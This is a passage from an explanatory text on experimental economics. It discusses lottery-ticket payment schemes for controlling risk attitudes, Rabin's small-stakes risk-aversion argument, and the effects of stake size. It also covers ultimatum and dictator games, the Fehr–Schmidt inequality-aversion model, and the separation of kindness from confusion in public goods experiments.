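This is a straight line in *t*, whatever the shape of *U*, because she can end up with only two amounts of money. She should therefore care only about the average number of tickets. The square-root player described earlier took $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If she is offered 40 tickets for sure or an even chance of 100 tickets or none, she should take the gamble, because it gives her a 50 percent chance of the prize instead of 40 percent.

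The method would also remove the difference between the two stag hunters. If a shared deer pays each hunter 100 tickets and a hare pays 50, each should hunt the deer when they think the other is more likely than not to join them. An experimenter can in theory induce any attitude to risk by converting points into tickets along a curve instead of a straight line.

This assumes that the subject prefers a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, and that she treats a chance of winning tickets as equivalent to the overall chance of the prize it gives her. Paying in tickets also doesn't remove her concern for others. If she cares whether the other player wins, she will care how many tickets he gets.

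Some of the evidence comes from *first-price auctions*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose each of *N* bidders privately learns what the object is worth to her, and every value in some range starting at zero is equally likely. If a bidder's utility is her profit raised to the power *r*, where *r* is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and ½ for a square-root one, and she expects the others to bid in proportion to their values, her best bid is

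bid = value × (*N* − 1) / (*N* − 1 + *r*).

With four bidders, she bids three quarters of her value if she is risk neutral and six sevenths if she has square-root utility. She bids more with square-root utility because she accepts a smaller profit for a better chance of winning.

Subjects paid in money bid more than the risk-neutral amount, but this does not establish that their utility is curved. Smith points out that a bidder who maximises (*v* − *b*)^*r* × *G*, where *v* is her value, *b* her bid and *G* her chance of winning, makes the same bids as one who maximises (*v* − *b*) × *G*^(1/*r*). The second bidder values money linearly but underestimates her chance of winning, and any number of mixtures of the two would fit the bids equally well. Tickets can help separate these explanations because they should remove the effect of curved utility but not the effect of a misjudged probability.

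Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, combine data from three studies of four-bidder auctions, with values on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They measure how quickly overbidding grows as the value of the object rises:

| How the experimenter paid the subjects | Extra overbidding per 100 points of value |
|---|---|
| Money | 10.7 |
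| Tickets, after earlier auctions for money | 11.0 |
| Tickets, no earlier auctions | 5.4 |
| Tickets, after earlier auctions for tickets | 0.7 |
| Tickets, after second-price auctions for tickets | −1.1 |

Tickets roughly halved overbidding among newcomers and almost eliminated it among people who had used them before. Subjects who had already learned to bid for money kept bidding as before. Berg and colleagues suggest that second-price auctions are good practice because the best bid is one's own value, so subjects can get used to tickets without also working out a strategy. These results support curved utility as part of the explanation for overbidding, although practice may also change bids for reasons unrelated to risk.

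Auction bids depend on beliefs about other bidders, so other researchers tested tickets in individual choices. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995) paid one group in tickets and another in money, and found that the ticket group departed further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when subjects had easy access to the average value of each option, even though this should have helped them choose correctly. After the paper appeared in a journal in 1999, most experimenters stopped using tickets. But in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2012), Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout used a simpler design and found a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality.

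Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, tried again with 119 subjects in Heidelberg. Each ticket gave a 1 percent chance of winning €5. In one task, subjects chose among four gambles on a coin:

| Gamble | Overall chance of €5 | Tickets for heads | Tickets for tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 40% | 52 | 28 |
| 3 | 44% | 72 | 16 |
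| 4 | 42% | 84 | 0 |

Everyone should have chosen gamble 3. Only 34 percent did, while 58 percent chose one of the two safer gambles. In another task, subjects made ten choices between a safer and a riskier option, with the riskier one becoming steadily more attractive. Only 17 percent of those who gave consistent answers switched to it at the right point, and only 11 people made the predicted choices in both tasks. In earlier studies at the same laboratory that used the same ten choices but paid in money, 15 to 26 percent switched at that point. The overall pattern of choices did not differ significantly between tickets and money.

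Anyone who chooses gamble 1 accepts a 38 percent chance of winning €5 when she could have had 44 percent. No utility function for money can explain this choice, however curved. She may be combining the probabilities incorrectly or treating tickets like money. Since people from the same subject pool make similar choices when the gambles pay money, their caution with money may also have little to do with the shape of their utility functions.

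Experimenters can instead reduce the risk itself. Oechssler and Sofianos mention studies that pay subjects the average result of making the same choice many times, for example in 50 auctions with the same bidding rule. Good and bad luck then largely cancel out. Bids in these auctions came much closer to the risk-neutral prediction, and in a similar study of choices between gambles, most subjects behaved as if they were risk neutral.

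### Caution over small stakes

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that curved utility explains caution in the laboratory. The square-root player valued an even chance of $100 or nothing at only $25 because her utility was the square root of her winnings. If it were instead the square root of her total wealth, and she already had $20,000, she would value the gamble at about $49.97, because her utility function would be almost straight over the $100 at stake.

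In 2000, Matthew Rabin built an argument on this observation. Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105, however rich or poor she was, and that each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. Her refusal means that gaining $105 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. On average, then, a dollar of the gain is worth at most 100/105, or 20/21, as much to her as a dollar of the loss. Since she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 20/21 of what it was every time her wealth rises by $205. If she became $10,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a tenth of what it is worth to her now.

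Let *m* be the value of an extra dollar at her present wealth. Even an unlimited gain cannot be worth more than

205*m* × [1 + 20/21 + (20/21)² + …] = 205*m* × 21 = 4,305*m*.

In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by a factor of at least 21/20 for every $205 she loses. Losing $3,075, which is fifteen such steps, costs her at least

205*m* × [1 + 21/20 + … + (21/20)¹⁴] ≈ 4,424*m*.

She would therefore turn down an even chance of losing $3,075 or winning any amount of money, and almost nobody is that cautious. Rabin showed that the conclusion is nearly as strange if she turns down the small bet only while her wealth is below $300,000. With wealth of $290,000, she would still refuse an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining $5.5 million.

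If people turn down small bets but accept attractive large ones, a curved utility function for total wealth cannot explain both. People may instead consider the money at stake in an experiment separately from everything else they own. A utility function equal to the square root of winnings may then describe their choices in the laboratory, but it will not predict what they do with their savings.

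Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, reply that the argument holds only if the same person refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. To show this, an experimenter would have to vary each subject's wealth and observe how her choices changed. Finding that many different people are cautious over small sums is not enough. This is a fair objection to treating the puzzle as proven, but it does not make the curvature needed to explain small-stakes caution any more plausible at a single level of wealth.

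### Mistakes that cost only cents

Subjects may also depart from a prediction because they lose very little by doing so. Suppose four people bid in a first-price auction, their values lie anywhere between $0 and $10, and a bidder with a value of $8 expects the others to bid three quarters of theirs. Her average profit depends on her bid as follows:

| Her bid | Profit if she wins | Chance of winning | Average profit |
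|---|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | $2.50 | 39.4% | 98.6 cents |
| $6.00 | $2.00 | 51.2% | 102.4 cents |
| $6.50 | $1.50 | 65.1% | 97.6 cents |

The best bid is $6, but bidding 50 cents too much costs her less than 5 cents on average. If her value were only $2, the best bid would earn her 0.4 cents on average, so she would have almost no reason to think about her bid.

Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argues that we should therefore judge bidders by how much expected payoff they give up, instead of by how far their bids are from the prediction. He concludes that, by this measure, the evidence against the simple models is too weak to reject them. Cox, Smith and Walker, whose auction research he was criticising, disputed his premise that payoffs are a more natural test than the bids themselves in a published comment.

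Harrison's point explains why a bidder might never notice her mistake, but it does not by itself explain why subjects overbid more often than they underbid, since the table shows that bidding 50 cents too low costs slightly less than bidding 50 cents too high. Careless bidding would produce errors in both directions, so the tendency to overbid still needs an explanation, such as an attitude to risk or a wish to win.

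The same consideration applies to the Heidelberg experiment on tickets. A subject who chose gamble 1 instead of gamble 3 lowered her chance of winning €5 by 6 percentage points, an expected loss of 30 cents. In the list of ten choices, a subject who stayed with the safer option for one row too many gave up 17.5 cents if that row counted. A coin toss decided which task counted, and only one of the ten rows could determine the payment, so this mistake cost her less than a cent on average. With so little at stake, her choices may be weak evidence of how she would treat tickets if the prize were large.

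### When higher pay changes behaviour

If low stakes are the problem, higher stakes should bring behaviour closer to the prediction, and sometimes they do. Cox and Sadiraj cite a review of 74 studies by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth, in which incentives improved average performance in 22 studies, made no difference in 28 and made it worse in 9. A later review found improvements mainly in studies of individual judgement and decisions, and little effect in games and markets. Another review found that larger rewards made subjects' responses less variable, as we would expect if money mainly reduces careless errors.

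Subjects' attitudes to risk may also depend on the stakes. According to *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs*, results published by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in 2002 suggest that choices involving imaginary or small sums are a poor guide to choices involving large ones.

An experiment by James Cox and David Grether shows how money can outweigh the wish to avoid a tedious task. They studied *preference reversals*, in which a person chooses a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then asks a higher price to sell the second bet. Subjects set their selling prices by choosing when to leave an auction as the price on a clock fell. For one bet, the clock started at $16 and fell by 5 cents a second, so it took 243 seconds to reach the bet's average value of $3.85. Subjects who found this tedious could leave early, but their recorded selling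 price would then be high. When the payoffs were imaginary, many subjects left early, and reversals remained common. When the payoffs were real, subjects waited long enough to give prices consistent with their choices, and the reversals disappeared after five rounds.

However, real payoffs did not remove the reversals in markets without repetition. In 1979, Grether and Charles Plott had compared real and imaginary payoffs in individual choices and found that reversals were somewhat more common with real money.

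Higher stakes have also had mixed effects in *centipede games*, where players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let the pot grow. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last move would end the game at once, because she would expect the next player to do so if she passed. Amnon Rapoport and his colleagues ran a three-player version with 60 matches. In the last fifteen, 72 percent of games ended at the first move when the maximum payoff was $2,560, compared with 2.6 percent when it was $25.60. But when Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij gave students a two-player version with ten times the payoffs of the original experiment, the students behaved much as earlier subjects had.

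When higher pay changes behaviour in such a game, it may do so by changing what players expect of each other. Palacios-Huerta and Volij also tested chess masters. After several matches in the laboratory, the masters always ended the game at the first move against other masters, but only 60 percent of the time against students. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so the difference probably reflects beliefs about the opponent. Another team did not find that chess masters ended the game so early, so this result is less certain.

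In a coordination experiment, two players earned money only if they picked the same option. When both options were equally good for both players, they coordinated more often for £15 than for 50 pence, though raising the prize from 50 pence to £5 made no difference. When the players would earn more from different options, the stakes had no effect. Higher pay gives people a reason to think harder, but this helps only if they can work out what to do by thinking harder. Higher pay may not help people who have misunderstood the payment rules but are confident that they understand them. Later experiments address this problem.

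### Whether dominance can be tested

Dominance requires that the payment outweigh everything else that matters to the subject. If we conclude that dominance held whenever subjects maximised their payoffs and failed whenever they did not, no behaviour could count against the prediction. This is circular in the same way as inferring Row's utility function from the choice it is supposed to explain.

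Smith considers what happens when an experiment contradicts a theory and a defender of the theory replies that the pay was too low. The experimenter repeats the experiment with several times the pay. If the result is the same, the defender can ask for still higher pay, and the theory becomes impossible to refute. If the subjects now behave as predicted, the experimenter has discovered something missing from the theory, which did not specify how much pay was needed. Smith calls it a minor scandal that economists complain of inadequate pay when their own models predict the same choice at any level of pay.

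Smith recommends that economists run new experiments that raise the rewards or make the task easier, and that theorists include the effort of making a decision in their models. Every test of a theory also tests assumptions about the apparatus, and scientists deal with this by improving the apparatus. For example, in 1905 the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of electrons that contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein accepted that either the theory or the experiment might be at fault. Within a year, Alfred Bucherer had found a problem with Kaufmann's experiments and obtained results that supported the theory.

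A commission on trades could be such a test. If subjects skip the last few trades because of the effort, paying them a few extra cents per trade should increase the volume. The experimenter would be testing this explanation for the failure of dominance by predicting a change she had not used to arrive at it. Her evidence would still be behaviour, and a successful test would not rule out that other things also mattered to the subjects.

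Higher pay will not overcome every competing motive either. Raising the stakes enough will outweigh a fixed amount of guilt, but not a concern for the other player that grows in proportion to what he stands to lose. Suppose we multiply every amount in the dollar dilemma by ten. If Row values a dollar for Column at 60 cents, she cooperates at the original stakes, where cooperating costs her $1 and brings Column $2, and she still cooperates when it costs her $10 and brings him $20. If she instead cares only about her own money, except that she would pay $1.50 to avoid the guilt of defecting, she cooperates at the original stakes but defects at the higher ones.

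## Experiments in which players give up money

Many experimenters have tested whether people care about each other's payoffs by giving players a chance to turn money down. In the *ultimatum game*, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide some money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed amount, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who only wants money for herself should accept any offer above zero. A proposer with the same aim, who expects her to accept, should offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

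### Typical offers and rejections

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first such experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. The 21 proposers offered 37 percent on average, and seven of them offered half. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. The subjects played again a week later, as Falk reports in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. This time the average offer was 32 percent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

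Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. The averages varied between places. Proposers offered 26 percent in one study in Peru, for example, and 51 percent in one in Japan.

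Offers in an ultimatum game are poor evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection also has a reason to offer a substantial share. A *dictator game* removes this reason, because the other player cannot reject the offer. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) cites a review in which dictators gave away 28 percent of the money on average, and 36 percent of dictators gave nothing. Fear of rejection therefore probably explains only part of what proposers offer.

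A responder's choice is easier to interpret. She moves last and knows exactly what each player will get if she accepts or rejects, so she does not have to guess what anyone else will do.

### Larger sums

Larger sums have little effect on the share that proposers offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found somewhat lower offers when more money was at stake, but offers differed by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest sums in their data. The experiments they compared also differed in other ways. Larney and colleagues included only experiments that deliberately varied the sum. Across 13 such comparisons in ultimatum games, offers were lower with larger sums by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In dictator games, they were lower by about 0.14 standard deviations. Larney and colleagues suggest that proposers in ultimatum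 games don't reduce their offers when the sum is large because they have more to lose from a rejection.

Their analysis does not cover responders, for whom the evidence is more mixed. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron (1995) ran the game in Indonesia with stakes of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders seemed as willing to reject a given percentage of a large sum as of a small one. But experimenters can only observe responses to low offers if proposers make them, and most proposers don't.

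Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, avoided this problem by using a design that encouraged low offers. They ran it in villages in India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 200 days' wages. Responders were less likely to reject a given percentage offer when the sum was larger, and at the highest stakes only one of 24 rejected the offer. A small laboratory study, *Money talks*, found a similar pattern. Its 28 participants rejected 56 percent of offers of a fifth of the money when the sum was small and 38 percent when it was larger.

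These results are consistent with people still caring about fairness when the stakes are high. A responder might be willing to pay up to $20 to reject an insulting offer. That amount is fixed, like the guilt discussed earlier, so the responder will turn down $1 out of $10 but accept $1,000 out of $10,000.

### What a rejection refutes

Weibull analyses a small version of the game, illustrated here with $100. The proposer can either split the money evenly, which ends the game with $50 each, or propose $90 for himself and $10 for the responder. She can reject only the uneven split.

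Early experimenters expected the proposer to ask for $90 and the responder to accept. Weibull points out that this prediction combines five hypotheses:

1. The responder prefers accepting the $10 to rejecting it.
2. The responder acts on her preferences.
3. The proposer knows that the first two hypotheses are true, or thinks it sufficiently likely.
4. The proposer prefers $90 for himself and $10 for the responder to an even split.
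5. The proposer acts rationally, given what he wants and knows.

If the responder rejects the $10, the first or second hypothesis is false. She may prefer that both players get nothing rather than divide the money so unequally, or she may have misunderstood the rules, a possibility that later experiments examine. If she did act on her preferences, her utility does not depend only on her own money, so the monotonic link does not hold for her. She has not violated non-satiation, however, because rejecting the offer also takes $90 away from the proposer, so the two outcomes differ in more than her own payoff.

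If the proposer splits the money evenly, at least one of the last three hypotheses is false, but we do not know which. He may like equality, or he may be selfish and think that the responder would probably reject $10. If he is selfish and risk neutral, he asks for $90 only if he thinks she will accept with probability above 5/9, since 5/9 of $90 is $50.

Many experimenters treated even splits and rejections as evidence against backward induction. Weibull objects that they had tested backward induction only in combination with an assumption about preferences. Since each player can rank the three outcomes in six ways, 36 different games fit the same rules and sums of money. If the players know each other's rankings, backward induction predicts an even split in 18 of these games, a request for $90 that the responder accepts in nine, and a request for $90 that she rejects in the other nine.

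Backward induction is therefore compatible with anything the players might do, unless we know something about their preferences. If the responder would rather reject $10 than accept it and the proposer knows this, an even split by a selfish proposer is evidence for backward induction.

### Offers the proposer could have made

If the responder cares only about the final amounts, she compares $10 for herself and $90 for the proposer with nothing for either of them. The other offer the proposer could have made is not part of either outcome, so it should not affect her choice.

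Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, studied small ultimatum games similar to Weibull's and varied the proposer's alternative to a given offer. Weibull, who discusses an earlier version of the paper, reports that rejections depended on this alternative. The evidence suggests that more responders would accept $10 if the proposer's only alternative were to offer nothing.

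This result is a problem for the monotonic link and also for any utility function that depends only on the final amounts, however it weighs the two players' money. Such a function assigns one number to accepting and another to rejecting. Those numbers stay the same when the experimenter changes the other offer, so the responder's choice should stay the same too. We can still represent her preferences with a utility function, but it must also depend on how the players reached the outcome.

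The result also affects how theorists should use backward induction. They usually analyse the last part of a game as if the players had started there. Suppose someone must choose between getting $10 while a stranger gets $90, and both getting nothing. Weibull guesses that most people would take the $10, although many reject the same division when the stranger has proposed it. A theorist who uses the first choice to predict how responders behave will therefore be wrong about some of them.

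One explanation is that responders react to the proposer's intentions. An offer of $10 seems mean if the proposer could have offered $50, but not if his only alternative was to offer less. The results of *Money talks* fit this explanation, since participants rejected 34 percent of offers from people and 18 percent of offers from computers. But they also fit a dislike of having less than another person, because a computer has no use for money and responders with that dislike have less reason to reject its offers.

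A player's ranking of outcomes may depend on what she thinks the other player wants. Weibull imagines a game in which a coin toss decides which of two people will divide some money, either evenly or with 90 percent for the person dividing it. Suppose each prefers to share evenly if she thinks the other would do the same, and otherwise prefers to keep 90 percent. The same two people could then both want to share or both want to keep 90 percent, depending on what they believe about each other. An observer who saw one pair share and another pair refuse therefore could not conclude that their characters differed.

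### A utility function for people who dislike inequality

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that became popular among experimental economists. It depends only on the final amounts, so it cannot account for the effect of offers the proposer could have made, but it gives definite predictions for many games. If a player gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, her utility is

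*x* − α(*y* − *x*) if she has the same or less, and

*x* − β(*x* − *y*) if she has more.

α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β measures how much she dislikes being ahead. If both are zero, she cares only about her own money. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and that β ≤ α, which means that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Suppose the proposer offers $10 out of $100. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 10 − α(90 − 10), or 10 − 80α, and rejecting gives her 0, so she rejects the offer if α is greater than 1/8. More generally, she rejects any offer below 100α/(1 + 2α) dollars. This is always less than $50, so she never rejects an even split.

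A proposer who is sure that the responder will accept gets a utility of 90 − 80β from keeping $90, compared with 50 from an even split. He prefers the even split if β is greater than 1/2. He would not choose anything in between, because each dollar he gives up narrows the gap by $2. If giving up the first dollar is worthwhile, he should continue until the amounts are equal. Under the model, a proposer who offers $40 does so because he expects the responder to reject a lower offer. A responder whose α is 2, for example, rejects anything below $40.

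Fehr and Schmidt also estimated how many people have each value of α:

| Share of people | α | Smallest acceptable offer out of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | $0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | $25 |
| 30% | 1 | $33.33 |
| 10% | 4 | $44.44 |

A selfish and risk-neutral proposer who knew these proportions would offer slightly more than $33.33. Nine out of ten responders would accept, so he would earn about $60 on average, compared with about $45 if he offered slightly more than $25 and about $56 if he offered enough to satisfy everyone. The model can therefore explain why even selfish proposers offer a substantial share. But *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2006) explains that Fehr and Schmidt chose the proportions to agree with earlier experiments, so the model's agreement with typical offers in those experiments is weak evidence that it is correct.

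The model also implies that the size of the sum doesn't affect players' choices, because multiplying all the amounts by ten multiplies all the utilities by ten. With α fixed, the model cannot explain why responders in India accepted offers of a low percentage more often when the sums were larger.

### Whether people give consistently

Experiments can also test whether any utility function fits the way people give money away, before researchers choose a particular one. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller asked subjects to make several dictator choices in which the cost of giving varied. They then checked whether each subject's choices satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the consistency test described earlier for shoppers, with money for oneself and money for someone else as the two goods.

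To see how this works, suppose a subject divides 60 tokens between herself and a stranger on two occasions. On the first, a token is worth $1 if she keeps it and $2 if she gives it away. On the second, it is worth $2 if she keeps it and $1 if she gives it away. People with different aims would divide the tokens differently:

| What she wants | When giving is cheap | When giving is expensive |
|---|---|---|
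| The most money for herself | $60 for her, $0 for the stranger | $120 for her, $0 for the stranger |
| The largest total | $0 for her, $120 for the stranger | $120 for her, $0 for the stranger |
| The most for whoever gets less | $40 each | $40 each |
| Fehr–Schmidt utility with β = 0.5 | $40 each | $120 for her, $0 for the stranger |

All four satisfy GARP. A subject would violate it if she kept $50 and gave $20 when giving was cheap, but kept $20 and gave $50 when giving was expensive. Each time, she could have chosen the other division and had 15 tokens left over to make herself, the recipient or both better off.

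According to Blanco and colleagues, Andreoni and Miller found that most subjects satisfied the axiom. Giving money away therefore doesn't show that a person lacks stable preferences, since her choices may fit a utility function as well as a selfish person's do. People with very different aims can satisfy the axiom, so to find out which function describes a subject, we have to look at how her giving changes with its cost. Even then, a function that fits her choices as a dictator may not predict what she does when the other player also has a choice.

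### The same people in four games

Blanco and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by having the same people play four games. Earlier studies had mostly compared different groups of people, for example by checking whether the proportion of generous choices in one game matched the proportion in another. Those proportions can match even if the people who are generous in one game are not generous in the other.

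Blanco and colleagues left out 11 of the experiment's 72 subjects because their answers did not give a unique estimate of α or β. Each game had $20 at stake, and subjects learned nothing about other people's choices until the end.

In an ultimatum game, each subject stated which offers she would accept. If she accepted $6 and rejected $5, Blanco and colleagues assumed she would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting $5.50, which gives her an α of 5.5/9, or about 0.61. To estimate β, they asked her to choose between $20 for herself with nothing for the other player and equal amounts for both, ranging from $0 to $20 each. If $12 each was the lowest equal amount she preferred, they assumed she was indifferent at $11.50 each, which gives her a β of about 0.43.

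About 50 of the 61 subjects were willing to give up at least $1 to make the amounts equal. If they understood the choice, the monotonic link does not hold for them. However, giving cost little on average. Only one of the four games determined the payments, a subject had an even chance of being the dictator in this game, and only one of the 21 choices counted. Giving up $8 in one of these choices therefore cost a subject less than 5 cents on average, although the other player had the same small chance of benefiting.

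Blanco and colleagues then used α and β to predict four other decisions, including the subject's own offer as a proposer in the ultimatum game and her contribution to a common fund. She had $10, and each dollar she contributed to the fund paid 70 cents to each of the two players. Contributing a dollar therefore cost her 30 cents and reduced her lead by $1, so she should contribute nothing if β is below 0.3.

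The other two decisions came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player chose first and the other saw that choice before responding. The players each got $14 if both cooperated and $10 if both defected, while a lone defector got $17 and the other player $7. If the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate for a utility of 14 or defect for 17 − 10β, so she should cooperate if β is above 0.3. The prediction for the first player assumes that she knows how common different values of β are.

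| Predicted decision | Subjects predicted to do it | Subjects who did it | Those predicted to do it who did | Others who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half if β is above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing if β is below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
| Cooperate second, after cooperation, if β is above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |
| Cooperate first if α is below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

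(The first row leaves out two subjects who offered more than half.)

The model predicted the number of even offers quite well, but not who would make them. Of the 33 people it predicted would offer half, 15 did not, while 11 others did. These errors largely cancel out in the total. The same happened with contributions to the fund. In both cases, the prediction for people with the relevant β does not depend on what they expect the other player to do, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain the errors.

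The results for the second player in the prisoner's dilemma were the reverse. Far fewer people cooperated than the model predicted, but players with a β above 0.3 were significantly more likely to cooperate than the others. This was the only one of the four decisions in which the estimates clearly helped predict what individuals would do.

Blanco and colleagues could easily have missed a weak relationship, because they had only 61 subjects, estimated each person's α and β from a single list of choices, and observed one decision per person in most games. But many subjects behaved consistently across games in ways that α and β did not capture. Those who cooperated as the second player also tended to offer more in the ultimatum game, contribute more to the fund and cooperate as the first player. Nine subjects offered half, cooperated in both roles and contributed at least half their money, while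 11 did the opposite in every case.

### Predicting new choices and refitting old ones

Fehr and Schmidt have a possible reply, because they say that their two numbers may partly represent a concern for other people's intentions as well as a dislike of inequality. If so, a β estimated from a dictator game could be wrong for other games, because the other player in a dictator game has done nothing to deserve kindness or punishment.

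Blanco and colleagues consider a version of this idea in which each person has two values of β, one for her dislike of being ahead and one for her wish to return kindness. This would explain much of the pattern they found if only the first value mattered in the dictator game, only the second mattered for offers and contributions, and both mattered for the second player in the prisoner's dilemma.

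This may be true, but the experiment does not confirm it, because the second β was added to fit the same results it is supposed to explain. To test the idea, an experimenter would have to use both values to predict people's choices in a new game.

A successful prediction is also weak evidence for a theory if a simpler theory makes the same prediction. Fehr and Schmidt's function implies that the second player in the prisoner's dilemma should defect if the first has defected, and 57 of the 61 subjects did. But a player who cares only about her own money would defect too, so this is no reason to prefer their function. Her response to cooperation is more informative, because a selfish player would still defect, while someone with a large enough β would cooperate.

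Fehr and Schmidt's estimates from earlier experiments partly held up with new subjects. Blanco and colleagues found a distribution of α that did not differ significantly from Fehr and Schmidt's, so the estimates successfully predicted α for the group as a whole. The distribution of β did differ significantly, and 23 of the 61 subjects had a β larger than their α, which the model rules out.

Seven subjects also rejected some offers of more than half. Blanco and colleagues discount these answers because such offers were very unlikely, but *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (2004) examines similar behaviour in an experiment in China. Fehr and Schmidt's function can explain the rejection of $60 out of $100 only if β is above 3, but they assume that β is always less than 1.

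Repeated play provides another test, because someone with a fixed α should accept the same offers every time. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played the game repeatedly with different partners. They found that responders became more likely to accept high offers as they gained experience. They compared the data with models in which people care about the distribution of money, return kindness and unkindness, or gradually learn which choices pay. Models in which people return kindness and unkindness fitted best. An estimate of α from a responder's first few games may therefore wrongly predict her choices in later ones, even if the rules and the sums of money stay the same.

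## Experiments that separate unusual preferences from mistakes

A responder who turns down $10 might resent the offer or might have misread the rules, and we can't tell which from her choice alone. Economists have studied this ambiguity most closely in the *public goods game*, in which players can keep their money or put it into a common fund that benefits the whole group.

Suppose four players have $20 each and can contribute any amount of it to a shared fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among them, so each dollar contributed gives every player 40 cents. A player who contributes a dollar loses 60 cents, while the other three gain $1.20 between them, so the group gains 60 cents. If all four contribute everything, they end up with $32 each. But a player who keeps her $20 while the others contribute everything ends up with $44. Contributing nothing is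 therefore a dominant strategy for anyone who cares only about her own money.

A player whose utility is her own money plus *a* times the others' money contributes if *a* is greater than ½, the same threshold as in the dollar dilemma. A player who cares only about her own money may also contribute if she has not noticed that contributing loses her money.

In most experiments, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, points out that this cannot happen in a public-goods game, because players earn the most by contributing nothing and cannot contribute less than that, so every mistake looks like generosity. A player who picked an amount at random would contribute half her money on average. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, combined 237 published games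 and found that players contributed an average of 49 percent of their money in the first round. Contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. Generous players may have given up when others contributed less than they did, or confused players may have learned that contributing was costing them money.

### Paying players by rank

Andreoni tried to separate the two explanations by removing the reasons for kindness. He divided 120 students equally among three conditions. They played ten rounds in groups of five that changed at random each round. Each student had 60 tokens per round. She earned one cent for each token she kept, and every member of the group earned half a cent for each token she contributed.

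In the Regular condition, students received what they earned in the game. In the Rank condition, Andreoni paid them by how their earnings ranked within their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing still made students the most money, but the five payments always added up to $4, so a contribution could only move money from the contributor to the others. In the Regular condition, contributing a token cost half a cent and brought the others two cents, which is worthwhile for anyone with *a* above ¼. In the Rank condition, contributing is worthwhile only if *a* is above 1.

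Learning her rank might also make a student more competitive, or help her understand the game. Andreoni therefore added a third condition, RegRank, in which students learned their ranks but received their ordinary earnings.

| Condition | Learned their rank | Paid by | Tokens contributed | Decisions to contribute something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | No | Earnings | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| RegRank | Yes | Earnings | 22.8% | 56.8% |
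| Rank | Yes | Rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributes contributions in the Rank condition to confusion, and the difference in contributions between RegRank and Rank to kindness. The difference between Regular and RegRank could be due to either. By this method, averaged over the ten rounds, 33 percent of decisions to contribute were due to confusion, 43 percent to kindness, and 23 percent to one or the other. Confusion accounted for 81 percent of these decisions in the first round and 14 percent in the last. The share due to kindness rose to 60 percent by the fifth round and then mostly declined. Andreoni suggests that some students tried to cooperate once they understood the game, and gave up when others did not.

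Andreoni also explains why his method may overstate confusion. Payment by rank is harder to understand than ordinary payment, and some people may be kind even when kindness only redistributes money. One student in the Rank condition, whom the method counts as confused, contributed nothing for the first half of the experiment and then everything, explaining that he wanted to "give others a chance".

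The estimates also depend on counting decisions rather than tokens, so a contribution of one token counts the same as a contribution of 60. Measured in tokens, contributions fell by nearly half when participants learned about ranks, so the unclear share is about twice as large.

### Computer partners

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban instead replaced the other players with computers for some subjects. Twenty subjects played ten rounds in ordinary groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. These 32 knew that nobody else would benefit from their contributions and that nothing they did would affect the computers' choices. Before each round, they also saw how much the computers would contribute, an amount based on what people contributed in the ordinary groups.

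Subjects contributed 52.8 percent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 percent when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban conclude that confusion accounts for 54 percent of contributions in the ordinary game, since 28.6 is 54 percent of 52.8.

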